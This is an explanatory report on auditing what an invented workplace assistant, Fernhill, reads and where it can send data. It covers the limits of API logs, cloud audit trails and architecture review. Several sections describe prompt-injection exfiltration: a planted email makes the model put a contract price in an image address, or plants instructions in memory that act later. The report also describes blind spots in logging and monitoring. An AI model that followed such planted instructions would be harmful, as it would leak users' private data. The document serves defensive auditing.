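# Auditing what an AI assistant can read and where it can send data when API logs omit retrieval and rendering

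## How an assistant reads, answers and is logged

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks by passing text to a language model. In most products, the model runs on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the rest of the program reaches it through the provider's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that the provider's servers accept). The rest is ordinary software that, for example, searches mailboxes and document stores, sends invitations, and displays the reply on a web page.

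The API log records the requests an application sends to the provider and the responses it gets back. Auditors often start with this log to find out what private material an assistant can read and where it can send that material. But much of the reading happens before a request is sent, and some of the sending happens after the response arrives, on machines that the provider never contacts.

An auditor needs to list the assistant's sources and its output channels. A source is anything whose content can enter the model's input, whether or not the user asked for it. An output channel is any route by which data can leave the assistant, including requests made by the program that displays its reply.

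### Fernhill, a fictional assistant

Take Fernhill, an invented assistant that an engineering firm offers to its staff. Employees open it in a browser tab. Its program runs on one of the firm's own servers, the application server, and calls a model at an outside provider. Fernhill has five sources:

- the message that the user types
- the user's mailbox
- the firm's shared documents
- web pages
- saved memory, a store of short notes that carry over from one of the user's conversations to the next

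It has four output channels:

- the reply, which the browser turns into a page and which can load images from external servers
- live web requests
- calendar invitations, which can go to people outside the firm
- writes to memory

Fernhill reaches the mailbox and the calendar through connectors, components that let an assistant read from or act in another service. Memory is on both lists because a note that Fernhill writes today is part of the model's input tomorrow. Data can therefore leave one conversation through memory and later leave the firm by another route.

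### The path of one question

A purchasing clerk types a question about Kelder, a supplier: "When is Kelder delivering the pumps, and can you set up a call with them?" The browser sends the question to the application server, and the provider has received nothing yet. The server's access log will normally show that a request arrived, but whether the server also keeps the words depends on the code Fernhill's developers wrote.

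The next step is retrieval, in which software finds outside material and adds it to the model's input. The application server queries the mail server and the document store for "Kelder" and reads the clerk's memory notes. Suppose it gets back four emails, a page of a contract and one note. The mail server and the document store can log those reads, but the API log can't include them because the model hasn't been called yet.

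The application server then assembles the input: the firm's standing instructions, the memory note, the retrieved passages, the clerk's sentence and a description of each available tool. At this point the server can still link each passage to the email or document it came from, but that link may be lost a few milliseconds later unless the developers save it.

The provider can assemble some of the model's input. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, OpenAI injects the tool descriptions into the system message, which carries the developer's standing instructions. When a request names a stored conversation, OpenAI also places that conversation's earlier items before the new input, according to *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main interface. A firm that logs only the requests it sends may therefore have less text than the model received.

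The API log is designed to record the model call. The provider's machines run the model and return text or a tool call, which is a structured message containing a function's name and arguments. The model only proposes calls to developer-defined functions. OpenAI describes a loop in five steps: the application sends a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs its own code with the arguments, sends a second request with the output, and receives a final response or further calls. In Fernhill's case, the application server sends the invitation to Kelder through the calendar connector. The API log holds the proposed invitation and whatever result the application reported back. The calendar service holds the invitation that was sent, which can differ from the proposed one if, for example, the connector's code adds a default attendee.

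Web requests can come from either side. If Fernhill's own server fetches a page, the outbound request crosses the firm's network and its firewall can log it. The firewall can't log requests made through the provider's hosted search, because they leave from the provider's network.

The last step is rendering, in which the user's program turns the model's text into a displayed page. Models often write in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. If the text contains an image reference, the clerk's browser requests the image from the server at that address. The API log contains the text, including the address, but doesn't show whether the browser loaded the image.

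| Step | Machine that acts | Logs that could capture it | What the API log holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Browser, application server | Application's access log | Nothing yet |
| Retrieval | Application server, mail server, document store; the provider if search is hosted | Logs of the mailbox, document store and memory store | Nothing, or an entry for the hosted search |
| Assembly of the input | Application server, with additions by the provider | A trace that the developers wrote, if any | The assembled request, once sent and if content logging is on |
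| Model call | Provider | API log | Request and response, with or without their text |
| Tool call | Application server or provider | Application log, firewall, the calendar or website concerned | The proposed call and the reported result |
| Returned text | Provider, application server | API log, application log | The reply, if content logging is on |
| Rendering | Browser | Company web proxy, the image server | The image address in the text, if content logging is on; no sign of the load |

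### Why sources and channels matter together

The assembled input combines the firm's instructions, the clerk's question and a stranger's email in one body of text. Prompt injection, which exploits this, is text in a source that the model follows as an instruction although it did not come from the user. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it. To exfiltrate data through prompt injection, an attacker needs a source that outsiders can write to, a source that contains data worth stealing, and a channel that reaches the attacker.

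An assistant can leak data just by loading a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a web address also transmits it, and that websites commonly log these requests. If an injected instruction gets the model to load a web address containing an email address or a document title, the attacker can read that value in the site's logs. The load can happen in the background, through an embedded image or a link preview, while the conversation on screen contains nothing sensitive. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) described ChatGPT's long exposure to this attack through Markdown images and reported that OpenAI had added a check that the user-facing program makes before displaying an image.

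In Fernhill, the attack could start with an outsider sending the clerk an email that mentions Kelder and tells the assistant to end its answer with an image whose address includes the contract price. When the clerk asks about the pumps, the assistant retrieves both that email and the contract page into the model's input. The model follows the instruction, and the browser sends the price to the outsider's server when it displays the reply.

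Neither list alone would have exposed this. An assistant can safely read a mailbox if it has no way to send data out, and an external image is harmless if no outsider can influence its address and the assistant has no private data to put in it. Fernhill's five sources and four channels make twenty pairs. Memory can also delay an instruction's effect, so one that reaches the notes on Monday can take effect on Thursday, when the email that carried it is no longer in the input.

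A log of the full text would contain two traces of the attack, the planted line and the image address. It would not show whether the image was loaded, or which email the line came from unless the application had included that in the input.

### What the provider's own search tools report

When developers hand retrieval to the provider, their log contains whatever the provider returns. OpenAI, for example, hosts a tool that searches files the developer has uploaded. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the default response contains an item with the ID of the search call and a message with citations to files. OpenAI lists the queries among the standard fields of a search call, but the response includes the search results only if the developer requests them through the `include` parameter. For each hit, these results give the file's ID and name, a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the retrieved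 text. A file whose planted instruction steered the reply may not be cited, and the default response would then not mention it.

Each log entry for OpenAI's web search shows whether the model searched the web, opened a page, or searched within a page. Entries for searches usually include the queries, but OpenAI warns that they don't always. The citations cover only the most relevant references. The full list of URLs the model consulted is often longer and is available on request. The tool has live web access unless the developer switches it to cached content, and that setting has no effect in an older preview version.

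Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides more information by default, but the contents are harder to read. Anthropic's *Web search tool* shows each search result with its address, title and date of last update. Apart from short readable extracts in the citations, the text of the page is encrypted. Only Anthropic's servers decrypt it, and the developer must send it back unaltered to continue the conversation. An auditor can therefore list the pages but may not be able to tell what was on them at the time.

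By default, newer versions of the tool let the model write code that filters search results before any text enters its input, so the log can include a page the model never read. Another setting, `response_inclusion`, is off by default and lets developers drop search blocks from the response once the code that used them has completed. Developers who turn it on to reduce clutter also remove those searches' queries and addresses from the log.

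Providers also keep their own records for a limited time. OpenAI normally retains abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and by default it stores data from its Responses interface for at least 30 days. For customers with Zero Data Retention, OpenAI excludes their content from the monitoring logs and does not store responses, even if a request enables storage. Data sent to a third party's tool server is subject to that third party's retention policy. OpenAI also keeps a separate compliance log for enterprise customers for 30 days, and advises those who need longer retention to download it continuously.

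### Four kinds of missing record

When an auditor finds no record of a retrieval or a transfer, where to look next depends on why the record is missing. The system may never record such events, may record them only if logging is enabled, or may record them without their content. The record may also be in another system.

Fernhill's assembly step is the event most likely to have gone unrecorded. Search software typically finds more passages than it uses, ranks them and discards the rest. Unless the developers wrote code to save the ranking and the origin of each passage kept, that information was not stored anywhere. Someone would have to write the logging code, because no existing setting turns it on.

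Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps some records only if a customer enables them. Its Bedrock service hosts models from several companies, and its CloudTrail service records the account's API calls. CloudTrail logs management events by default, but not data events. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* classifies direct model calls, such as InvokeModel and Converse, as management events. The data events include Retrieve, which searches a collection of documents that AWS calls a knowledge base, and RetrieveAndGenerate, which searches and then writes an answer with citations.

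A firm that keeps the default settings will therefore have log entries for its direct model calls but none for its knowledge-base searches. According to AWS's *Logging data events*, customers must explicitly select each type of resource they want to log and pay extra for it, which gives firms with heavy traffic a reason to leave this logging off. Requests through AgentCore Gateway, another Bedrock component for agents, are also data events, and AWS cautions that a busy gateway can quickly produce thousands of log entries.

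Bedrock's content filters check the input and the generated response but not the retrieved references, according to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*. The retrieved passages may therefore contain material the filters would have flagged, even if the filter record shows no flags.

CloudTrail's default entries also record calls without their content. The sample entry for InvokeModel in the AWS documentation gives the caller's identity, the time, the network address and the model's name, but not the prompt or the reply. For streamed replies, AWS writes a second event with token counts (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). Its example shows 18,694 tokens in and 356 out. An auditor could infer from counts like these that Fernhill's input contained much more than the clerk's one sentence, but could not tell from the entry what else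 it contained.

The text itself is available from a different AWS log, which customers must again switch on. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a record of full requests and responses that is off by default. It has limits that are easy to miss:

- It covers calls through one Bedrock endpoint, `bedrock-runtime`, and currently misses calls through another, `bedrock-mantle`.
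- It keeps bodies of up to 100 KB inside the log entry. Larger ones need a location in S3, Amazon's file storage, so a firm that set up only the CloudWatch destination can lack exactly the longest inputs, the ones with the most retrieved material.
- Customers choose which kinds of data to log, and a firm that ticked text alone has not asked for images.

In the remaining case, another system holds the record. The mail server may have logged Fernhill's reads, the calendar service has the invitation, a company proxy may have the image request, and Microsoft keeps audit records for its own assistants. In an AWS example, some users of Amazon Q Business, AWS's ready-made workplace assistant, can no longer get information that it used to give them. The investigator enables data events for the assistant and for the stored files behind it, then examines the two together.

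Auditors need to interpret such outside records with care, because many assistants search an index built in advance from copies of the documents. In that design, the document store logs a read when the index is built, perhaps weeks before the clerk's question, but not when the clerk asks it. The fullest record of a successful exfiltration may be the access log of the attacker's server, which an auditor is unlikely to obtain.

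### What a log of the full input still leaves open

If Fernhill's developers have enabled every content log their provider offers, and have made sure that the logs cover the whole input, including anything the provider added, the logs will contain word for word any retrieved passage that the application placed in the input. An auditor who searches them for the contract price will find each conversation in which the model received it. The logs are therefore strong evidence of what the model received. API logs omit the retrieval step, but they can contain the full text that the step supplied to the model.

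The fields that AWS lists for an invocation log entry include the time, the caller, the model, the request and response bodies and their token counts, but there is no field for where a passage came from. The sentence "Kelder now delivers on 14 March" might have come from an email, a shared document, a web page or a memory note, and it looks the same in the log in each case unless the application wrote a label next to it.

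Applications can write such labels. Anthropic accepts search results as a distinct content type, where developers supply a source and title with the text, and Claude's citations then include both. But the label's accuracy depends on the code that fills it in, and it identifies the immediate source at most. If a colleague had pasted the outsider's email into a shared project file, Fernhill would correctly label the passage as a shared document, without showing that an outsider wrote it.

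## The case for extending the logs

Engineers who want to extend the logs argue that only a record shows what happened, to whom and when. Fernhill, for example, can send calendar invitations to outsiders. A reviewer who reads the code and the permissions will find this route and approve it, because the firm wants it. On Tuesday Fernhill uses it to invite Kelder to a call. On Wednesday, following a planted instruction, Fernhill sends a stranger an invitation with the contract price in the description. The code, the permissions and the network rules are the same on both days, so the reviewer can tell the theft from the ordinary use only with a record of what each invitation contained.

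A record also shows the extent of the damage. Once the firm finds the planted email, it needs to know whose questions brought that email into the model's input, on which dates, and what else was in the input at the time. An architecture review, which examines code, configuration, permissions and network rules, can only narrow the possible exposure to everything those employees could open. In a firm with loose permissions, that could be most of the document store, whereas a good log might narrow it to three conversations and one contract.

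### A sufficient record of one answer

To settle a later dispute about the clerk's question, an auditor would want these entries:

| Entry | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Retrieval query | Fernhill may have searched for something other than what the clerk typed |
| Document identifiers and versions | An identifier alone leads to today's text, which a colleague may have edited since |
| Permissions applied | The search may have used the clerk's access rights or the wider rights of a service account |
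| Exact model input, or its hash | Retrieval software often finds passages that never reach the model |
| Tool arguments and results | They show what Fernhill tried to send and what the other service reported back |
| Returned text | It contains any link or image address that the model wrote |
| Rendered version | The displaying program may have removed an image or added a link preview |
| Outbound requests | The full address, the time and the machine show what left and from where |

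A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Any change to the text gives a different hash, and nobody can compute the text from the hash. If Fernhill stores only the hash of each input, an auditor can rebuild the input from the stored documents and check whether its hash matches. But one misplaced space makes the check fail, and the failure doesn't show where the texts differ. The auditor therefore needs the exact document versions, their order and the template that Fernhill used that day. A hash also protects short or predictable texts poorly, since anyone can hash a list of guesses and compare.

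### Joining the entries

These entries come from several machines with separate logs. If forty employees are using Fernhill in the same minute, an auditor who has only timestamps can't reliably tell which mailbox search belongs to which question.

The usual remedy is a shared identifier. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for operational data. It records each step of a job as a span, an entry with a start time, an end time and named attributes. All spans from one job carry the same trace ID, which programs pass to one another in a standard form called W3C Trace Context.

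Traces can still break where one program hands over to another. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article from the database vendor Greptime, describes this problem in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between assistants and outside tools. The assistant and the tool's server produced separate traces, with nothing to connect them. OpenTelemetry's newer conventions for MCP connect the two if both sides pass on the trace ID.

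In Fernhill, the joining could work like this:

1. When the clerk's question arrives, the application server creates a trace ID and stores it with the clerk's identity and the conversation's ID.
2. Each search of the mailbox, the document store and memory writes a span with that trace ID, the query and the documents found.
3. The span for the model call also stores the ID that the provider gave its response, which leads to the matching entry in the API log.
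4. The span for the invitation stores the ID that the calendar service assigned to it, which leads to that service's own log.
5. The web address of the page showing the reply includes the conversation's ID, so that later reports from the browser can name it.

Each memory note also has to store the trace ID of the conversation that produced it, because a note that Fernhill writes on Monday and reads on Thursday belongs to two traces. Without that ID, an auditor investigating a leak on Thursday could trace it to the note but not to Monday's conversation.

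### Recording part of the rendering step

Fernhill's developers can learn about some image loads from the clerk's browser. A Content Security Policy is a set of rules that a web server sends with a page, including an allowlist of the hosts from which the browser may load images. The browser refuses images from other hosts and can report each refusal to an address the developers choose. If the allowlist contained only the firm's own servers, the browser would block the image carrying the contract price and would normally send the developers a report.

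Developers can also apply the rules in report-only mode, in which the browser loads the content anyway and reports what the rules would have blocked. A report-only rule that permits no images would create log entries for ordinary image loads.

Browser reports have several blind spots:

- A blocking policy produces no report for a permitted host, even if an outsider can collect data there.
- Some browsers shorten an outside address to its host name, which removes the part that held the price.
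- Image rules don't apply when the clerk clicks a link and leaves the page.
- A lost connection or a browser extension can stop a report, and a mobile app that draws the reply with its own code may never send one.

A company web proxy, which carries staff web traffic, can record loads that succeeded. For encrypted traffic, it normally records only the host name, unless the firm sets it to decrypt the connection. It doesn't record traffic from a laptop or phone that connects some other way. Its entries include a device and a time but no conversation, so an auditor would have to match them with Fernhill's trace by host name and by time, to the second.

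Some firms also send their model calls through a gateway, a program that forwards them to the provider and logs them. Wang (2026), writing for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, acknowledges that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, so retrieval, local tools and any calls that bypass it need separate logging.

### What Microsoft records about Copilot

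Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, has a log of what it reads. If an organisation has auditing on, Microsoft writes a record of each interaction without further setup. Three of the record's fields relate directly to sources and output channels.

**AccessedResources** lists the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed to answer the request. It gives each item's identifier, address, type, name and any sensitivity label. It also gives the action, such as read or modify, whether the action succeeded, and details of any policy that blocked or restricted it. A flag shows whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection from that item. If the detector worked, an auditor could find the planted email from this field alone, which no API log would allow. But Microsoft lists no version number for the item, so an auditor who opens the file later may read a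 different text.

**AISystemPlugin** gives the name, identifier and version of each plugin. The identifier `BingWebSearch` means Copilot used the public web for the request. The field's listed parts don't include the search terms or the pages found.

**Messages** contains an identifier for each prompt and reply, a flag showing which of the two it is, and a flag for detected jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its restrictions. It doesn't include the text of the prompts or replies. Microsoft says customers can see that text in another part of Purview, its compliance portal. For assistants built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft says only that this tool "attempts to retrieve" the text, so an auditor shouldn't count on getting it.

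Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* includes a sample record from December 2023, when a user asked Copilot something through Bing. The record lists a read of `Document1.docx`, the use of Bing web search, one prompt, one reply and the ID of the thread they belong to. An auditor can learn from it that a company document and a public web search contributed to the same exchange. The record doesn't show whether any words from the document went into the search, which someone investigating a leak would most want to know.

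In another sample, from Word, the AccessedResources field is empty, but the Contexts field names the document in use, `AboutElephants.docx`. An auditor who searched only AccessedResources for that file would miss the interaction.

Microsoft's list of common properties has no field for requests made during rendering. Microsoft introduces the list as "some of the common properties", so the omission is good evidence of a gap but not proof. According to a Microsoft training page, the records also omit the device's identity, and Microsoft doesn't support auditing of Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off.

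A field may also be empty because Microsoft had not yet begun to fill it. Microsoft's *MC720180* (2024), a notice to administrators, announced that from mid-March 2024 AccessedResources would include a link to the recording for Copilot's interactions in meetings. In earlier records, Copilot may have used a recording even if the field is empty.

### Two designs that can hold the text

OpenAI's compliance logs cover ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for companies, and contain much more text. Elastic, which sells software for searching logs, documents eight categories of event. The category for connected apps records ChatGPT's request, the app's response, the user and the conversation ID. In Elastic's sample, ChatGPT searches Slack, a workplace chat service, for up to 20 messages posted in the general channel after 14 July 2026. The auditor can read the search itself, which Microsoft's common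 properties don't include.

The other categories include conversation messages and the activity of custom agents, with their connector calls and memory reads and writes. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, also has a log, with fields for prompts, replies, tool inputs and decisions to approve or deny a suggested tool call. As Elastic describes them, none of the eight categories is for requests that the user's browser makes during rendering.

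Since December 2025, OpenAI has supplied these logs as immutable files, each covering a fixed time window, with a delay of minutes, according to an update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024). Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation* gives the delay as up to 30 minutes for 99% of events. That is fast enough for an investigation, but an alert based on these files would usually arrive after the data had been sent.

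Fernhill couldn't rely on the ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs anyway. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, warns that they don't cover applications that a customer's developers build on OpenAI's API. The exclusion may not be total, because a quickstart guide from OpenAI (2025) allows the ID of an API organisation as well as that of a ChatGPT account. But Fernhill searches the mailbox from the firm's own server, so OpenAI never receives the search and can't log it.

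Fernhill's developers would have to write these entries themselves, but they could use the terms in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It defines a span for retrieval, with attributes for the data source, the query and the documents found. Each document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score. Other attributes hold the standing instructions, the model's input and output, and the arguments and results of tool calls. None of the listed attributes covers document versions or permissions, so Fernhill would need to add its own.

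The attributes that hold this content are all opt-in, as are the retrieval query and the list of documents. A firm can therefore follow the conventions and still have no record of what its assistant read. It would have the model's name, the token counts and the timings, which an engineer needs to find out why a reply was slow. OpenTelemetry also allows logging software to filter or truncate messages, so even a firm that opts in should check that it is storing whole inputs.

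OpenTelemetry's conventions are still changing. Wang reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Greptime reports that version 1.37 renamed the provider attribute and replaced the separate event for each message with combined fields. An auditor's saved search for the old names could return nothing even though the data is there.

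| Part of the record | Copilot audit record | ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs | OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval query | No field listed | Yes, for connected apps | Opt-in |
| Documents | Identifier and name, no version | Whatever the connected app returned | Opt-in, identifier and score |
| Permissions applied | Sensitivity label, and any policy that blocked or restricted access | The user's identity | No attribute listed |
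| Tool arguments and results | Plugin's name, identifier and version | Yes, for connected apps | Opt-in |
| Returned text | Identifier, with the text in another tool | Yes | Opt-in |
| Requests during rendering | No field listed | No category of their own | No span defined |

The table supports extending the logs to cover retrieval, since two of the three designs can record the query and all three can identify documents. For rendering, a firm has to rely instead on the browser reports and proxies described above.

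### The duty to log in EU law

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring by the provider after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system.

The article sets out minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant. The article doesn't mention retrieval, rendering or outbound requests.

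The duty hasn't started yet. For systems that count as high-risk because of their use, it applies from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. For AI embedded in products that already fall under EU safety law, it applies from 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the first group's date from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that the amendments were in force. Providers' related duty to retain logs, under Article 19, also starts for the first group on 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*.

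Fernhill answers questions about pumps and suppliers, so the AI Act's logging duty in Article 12 probably doesn't apply to it. That could change if the firm started using it to rank job applicants. Until then, the duty gives the firm no reason to extend its logs.

### Cost

For a firm of Fernhill's size, the raw content is modest in volume and cheap to keep as plain files, although OpenTelemetry gives high storage costs as one reason for leaving content out by default. Suppose 500 employees each ask 20 questions a day, each question takes two model calls, and every input is as long as the 18,694-token one in the AWS example. At roughly four characters per token, the inputs come to about 1.5 GB a day, or less than 400 GB in a working year.

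Extending the logs costs money because tracing services often charge by volume and engineers have to write the logging code and repair it whenever a connector changes. Microsoft's standard auditing includes records for its own assistants. For AI applications from other companies, Microsoft charges by the record, keeps the records for 180 days, and creates them only after the customer turns on billing. A firm trying to save money may therefore have good records for Copilot but none for the other assistants its staff use.

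### Privacy

Privacy is the harder objection, because a full log is a second copy of the firm's private material, outside the permissions that protect the original. If Fernhill writes each input into its traces, an engineer investigating slow replies can read the clerk's email. Greptime notes that anyone with access to the traces can see text stored on spans. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference on the span.

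Leaving the text out of the logs protects privacy less than one might expect. Microsoft's schema marks file names, file addresses and message identifiers as personal data. The name of a file about an employee's sick leave, for example, reveals a lot even without the file's contents.

Logs can also outlast the material they copy. Cyberhaven notes that a conversation remains available through OpenAI's compliance interface for up to 30 days after the user deletes it. Anything a firm has exported by then stays until the firm deletes it. If the firm sends its traces to an outside tracing service, the log becomes another output channel and, by design, carries the most sensitive text. Wang describes a setting in TrueFoundry's gateway that strips inputs and outputs from the traces it exports.

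These objections are reasons to limit what a firm keeps and for how long, but the firm still has good reason to keep something. Fernhill could hold identifiers, versions and hashes for a year, and full inputs for a few weeks in a separate store that logs who reads it. After those weeks, a hash is useful only if the original document survives, and web pages often don't. Data leaves the system in tool arguments and outbound addresses, so it makes sense to keep their full text longest. Those entries are short, and they show what an outsider received.

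### Omissions that nobody notices

A log can also be missing information without any sign of the gap. Reports in August 2025 revealed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read files without leaving a complete audit entry. Tony Redmond (2025) confirmed in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* that Microsoft has since fixed the fault. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, Microsoft didn't notify its customers.

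This is the strongest evidence against relying on logs alone. A customer who searched the audit records for a confidential file and found no entry would reasonably have concluded that Copilot hadn't read it, and could have been wrong. Anyone using records from before the fix should treat a missing entry as inconclusive. OpenAI's immutable files wouldn't prevent this kind of fault, because immutability protects entries from later changes but doesn't ensure that the software records every event.

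Tracing can also lose entries through routine sampling. Engineers who trace a system to measure its speed often keep only a sample of the traces, and OpenTelemetry's conventions specify which attributes software should set early so that it can decide what to sample. Keeping one trace in a hundred is enough to measure delays, but the conversation an auditor needs will probably be missing.

Those who favour logging answer that a firm should compare independent logs of the same events. If the mail server shows that Fernhill read four of the clerk's emails but Fernhill's trace lists only three, there is a fault to investigate. Numbering the entries in sequence also exposes deletions. But comparison works only where two systems record the same event. A search of a prebuilt index leaves no record in the document store, and an image loaded over the clerk's home connection may leave none in the company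 proxy.

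## The case for reviewing the architecture

Engineers who favour architecture review try to reach some conclusions without a log. Suppose Fernhill's web page has had a rule since its launch that makes the browser block every image from outside the firm. The firm can then know that the contract price never left through an outside image, even without a record of what the clerk's browser loaded.

An architecture review can rule out transfers that the logs wouldn't record. If the code, permissions or network rules made a transfer impossible, it didn't happen, and the missing record doesn't matter. If they allowed it, the review shows only that it could have happened. A year of clean logs doesn't make an open route safe, because there may have been no attacks that year, or an attacker may have used a route the logs don't cover.

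| Reviewer's conclusion | The log has an entry for the transfer | The log has no entry |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer impossible | The review or the log is wrong | It didn't happen |
| Transfer possible | It happened | It may have happened unrecorded, and it still can |

An architecture review can replace a log only where it shows that a transfer was impossible, and only for the period when the reviewed rules were in force, because settings can change after the review.

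ChatGPT has an optional setting of this kind, called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits web browsing to cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An auditor who accepts that description can rule out data theft through live browsing while the mode was on, even without a browsing log. Other routes still need review. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that some risk may remain through connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features.

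### From source to output channel

Reviewers find out which transfers are possible by following data from where it enters a system to where it can leave. Programmers check ordinary software the same way. For example, they mark a function that fetches secrets and a line that prints text, then check whether any path through the program connects the two.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes applying this method, source-sink analysis, to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. This report uses "source" more broadly. The firm's contracts count as a source here because Fernhill reads them, but an outsider who can't edit them can't use them to influence Fernhill.

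OpenAI adopted the method because it doesn't expect to recognise every malicious text. Its example is a 2025 email that posed as a follow-up about restructuring and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. OpenAI reports that filters placed in front of the assistant usually miss attacks this well developed, so it tries to limit what a successful attack can do. A mechanism called Safe Url checks outgoing addresses for information from the conversation. If it finds any, it either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it. A reviewer would give this less weight than a rule that refuses all outside addresses, since a detector can miss some of that information.

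Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions for data theft: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The attack on Fernhill met all three. OpenAI's pair leaves the private data condition implicit. Because private data is necessary for the theft, developers can also prevent it by keeping such data away from the assistant.

Invariant Labs, a research group that belongs to the security company Snyk, turned the three conditions into a procedure called toxic flow analysis. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps:

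1. Draw a graph of every order in which the assistant might use its tools. Mark how far each tool's output deserves trust, how sensitive its data is, and whether it can send data out.
2. Search the graph for sequences that would break security, and score them.

Invariant Labs (2025) argues that reviewers must consider every possible combination of tools, because an assistant may use any of them at runtime. Twenty tools have more than a million combinations. Checking for data theft requires far fewer cases, because a theft needs only three roles. Trying each tool in each role gives at most 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cases, and any larger dangerous combination contains one of these.

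One tool can also fill all three roles, according to *Issue Code Reference*, Invariant Labs' list of its scanner's warnings. Willison's example is a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub. The connector could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private projects, and publish proposed changes.

The scanner's definition of a data leak leaves out rendering, which matters for Fernhill. All three components of the definition are tools, and the browser that loads an image isn't a tool, so a reviewer has to add rendering by hand. The scanner also shows a tool in green if someone has put it on the list of exceptions, even if the scanner detects a problem. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) described the technique as still in its early stages and as a way to find potentially unsafe paths for further investigation.

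### Why reviewers assume that any source can reach any channel

An ordinary program's code determines which data goes where. If a payroll program never passes salaries to its printing function, a reviewer can see that in the code and rule out that path. A language model has no such code to read. *GIF* (2026), a proposal for tracking information through language models, points out that any token may weakly affect any later one.

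Reviewers therefore treat the model as a component that might do anything with its input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from organisations including Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that security must not depend on the model's behaviour, and that something outside the model must check every request the model makes. The paper analyses eleven real attacks and classifies them all as failures to control where information flowed.

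Information-flow control makes the assumption precise. This technique attaches labels such as "confidential" or "untrusted" to data and tracks them through a system. If a model's inputs have the label sets L₁ to Lₙ, its output gets their union, L₁ ∪ … ∪ Lₙ. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this rule sound, meaning that it misses no real flow, but possibly too conservative.

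Labels can spread to harmless text during Fernhill's ordinary work. When the clerk asks for a delivery date, Fernhill retrieves an outsider's email and a confidential contract, then answers "14 March". The reply inherits the labels "untrusted" and "confidential" from these sources, although it contains neither a planted instruction nor the contract price. A program that blocked confidential text from going to outsiders would block an invitation to Kelder that included the date. After a few such steps, nearly everything has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish dangerous transfers from harmless ones.

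Reviewers of ordinary software have to dismiss false positives, which *Soundness Checking of Taint Flow Models* (2026) defines as flows that an analysis reports but that cannot occur in practice. A reviewer has much less evidence for dismissing one when the data passes through a language model.

Researchers are trying to reduce the false alarms. One method, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* credits to Siddiqui and colleagues, identifies the messages that influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those alone, so that the reply needs fewer labels. *GIF* proposes measuring how strongly each passage affects the output. These measurements can help a team decide which alarms to examine first, but showing that a passage had little influence is weaker than showing that it could have had none, so they can't replace a log in the way described above.

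Most reviewers accept the false alarms, which waste an hour or so each, because a missed path does more harm. It makes the claim of impossibility false, and the firm may have relied on that claim when it decided not to keep a log.

### Fernhill's 36 combinations

To apply the three conditions to Fernhill, a reviewer first sorts its sources:

| Source | Can outsiders influence it? | Does it hold private data? |
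|---|---|---|
| User's message | No | Yes |
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes |
| Shared documents | No | Yes |
| Web pages | Yes | No |
| Memory | Indirectly | Yes |

Memory counts as open to outsiders because planted instructions can reach it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a planted instruction enter the app's saved memories. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by including them in the addresses of invisible images.

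Fernhill's rendered replies, web requests and invitations can reach outsiders, while writes to memory stay inside the assistant. Three sources can carry an attacker's instruction, four hold data worth stealing, and three channels reach outsiders, so the reviewer has 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations to examine. The earlier count of twenty source-channel pairs didn't separate the source of the instruction from the source of the stolen data.

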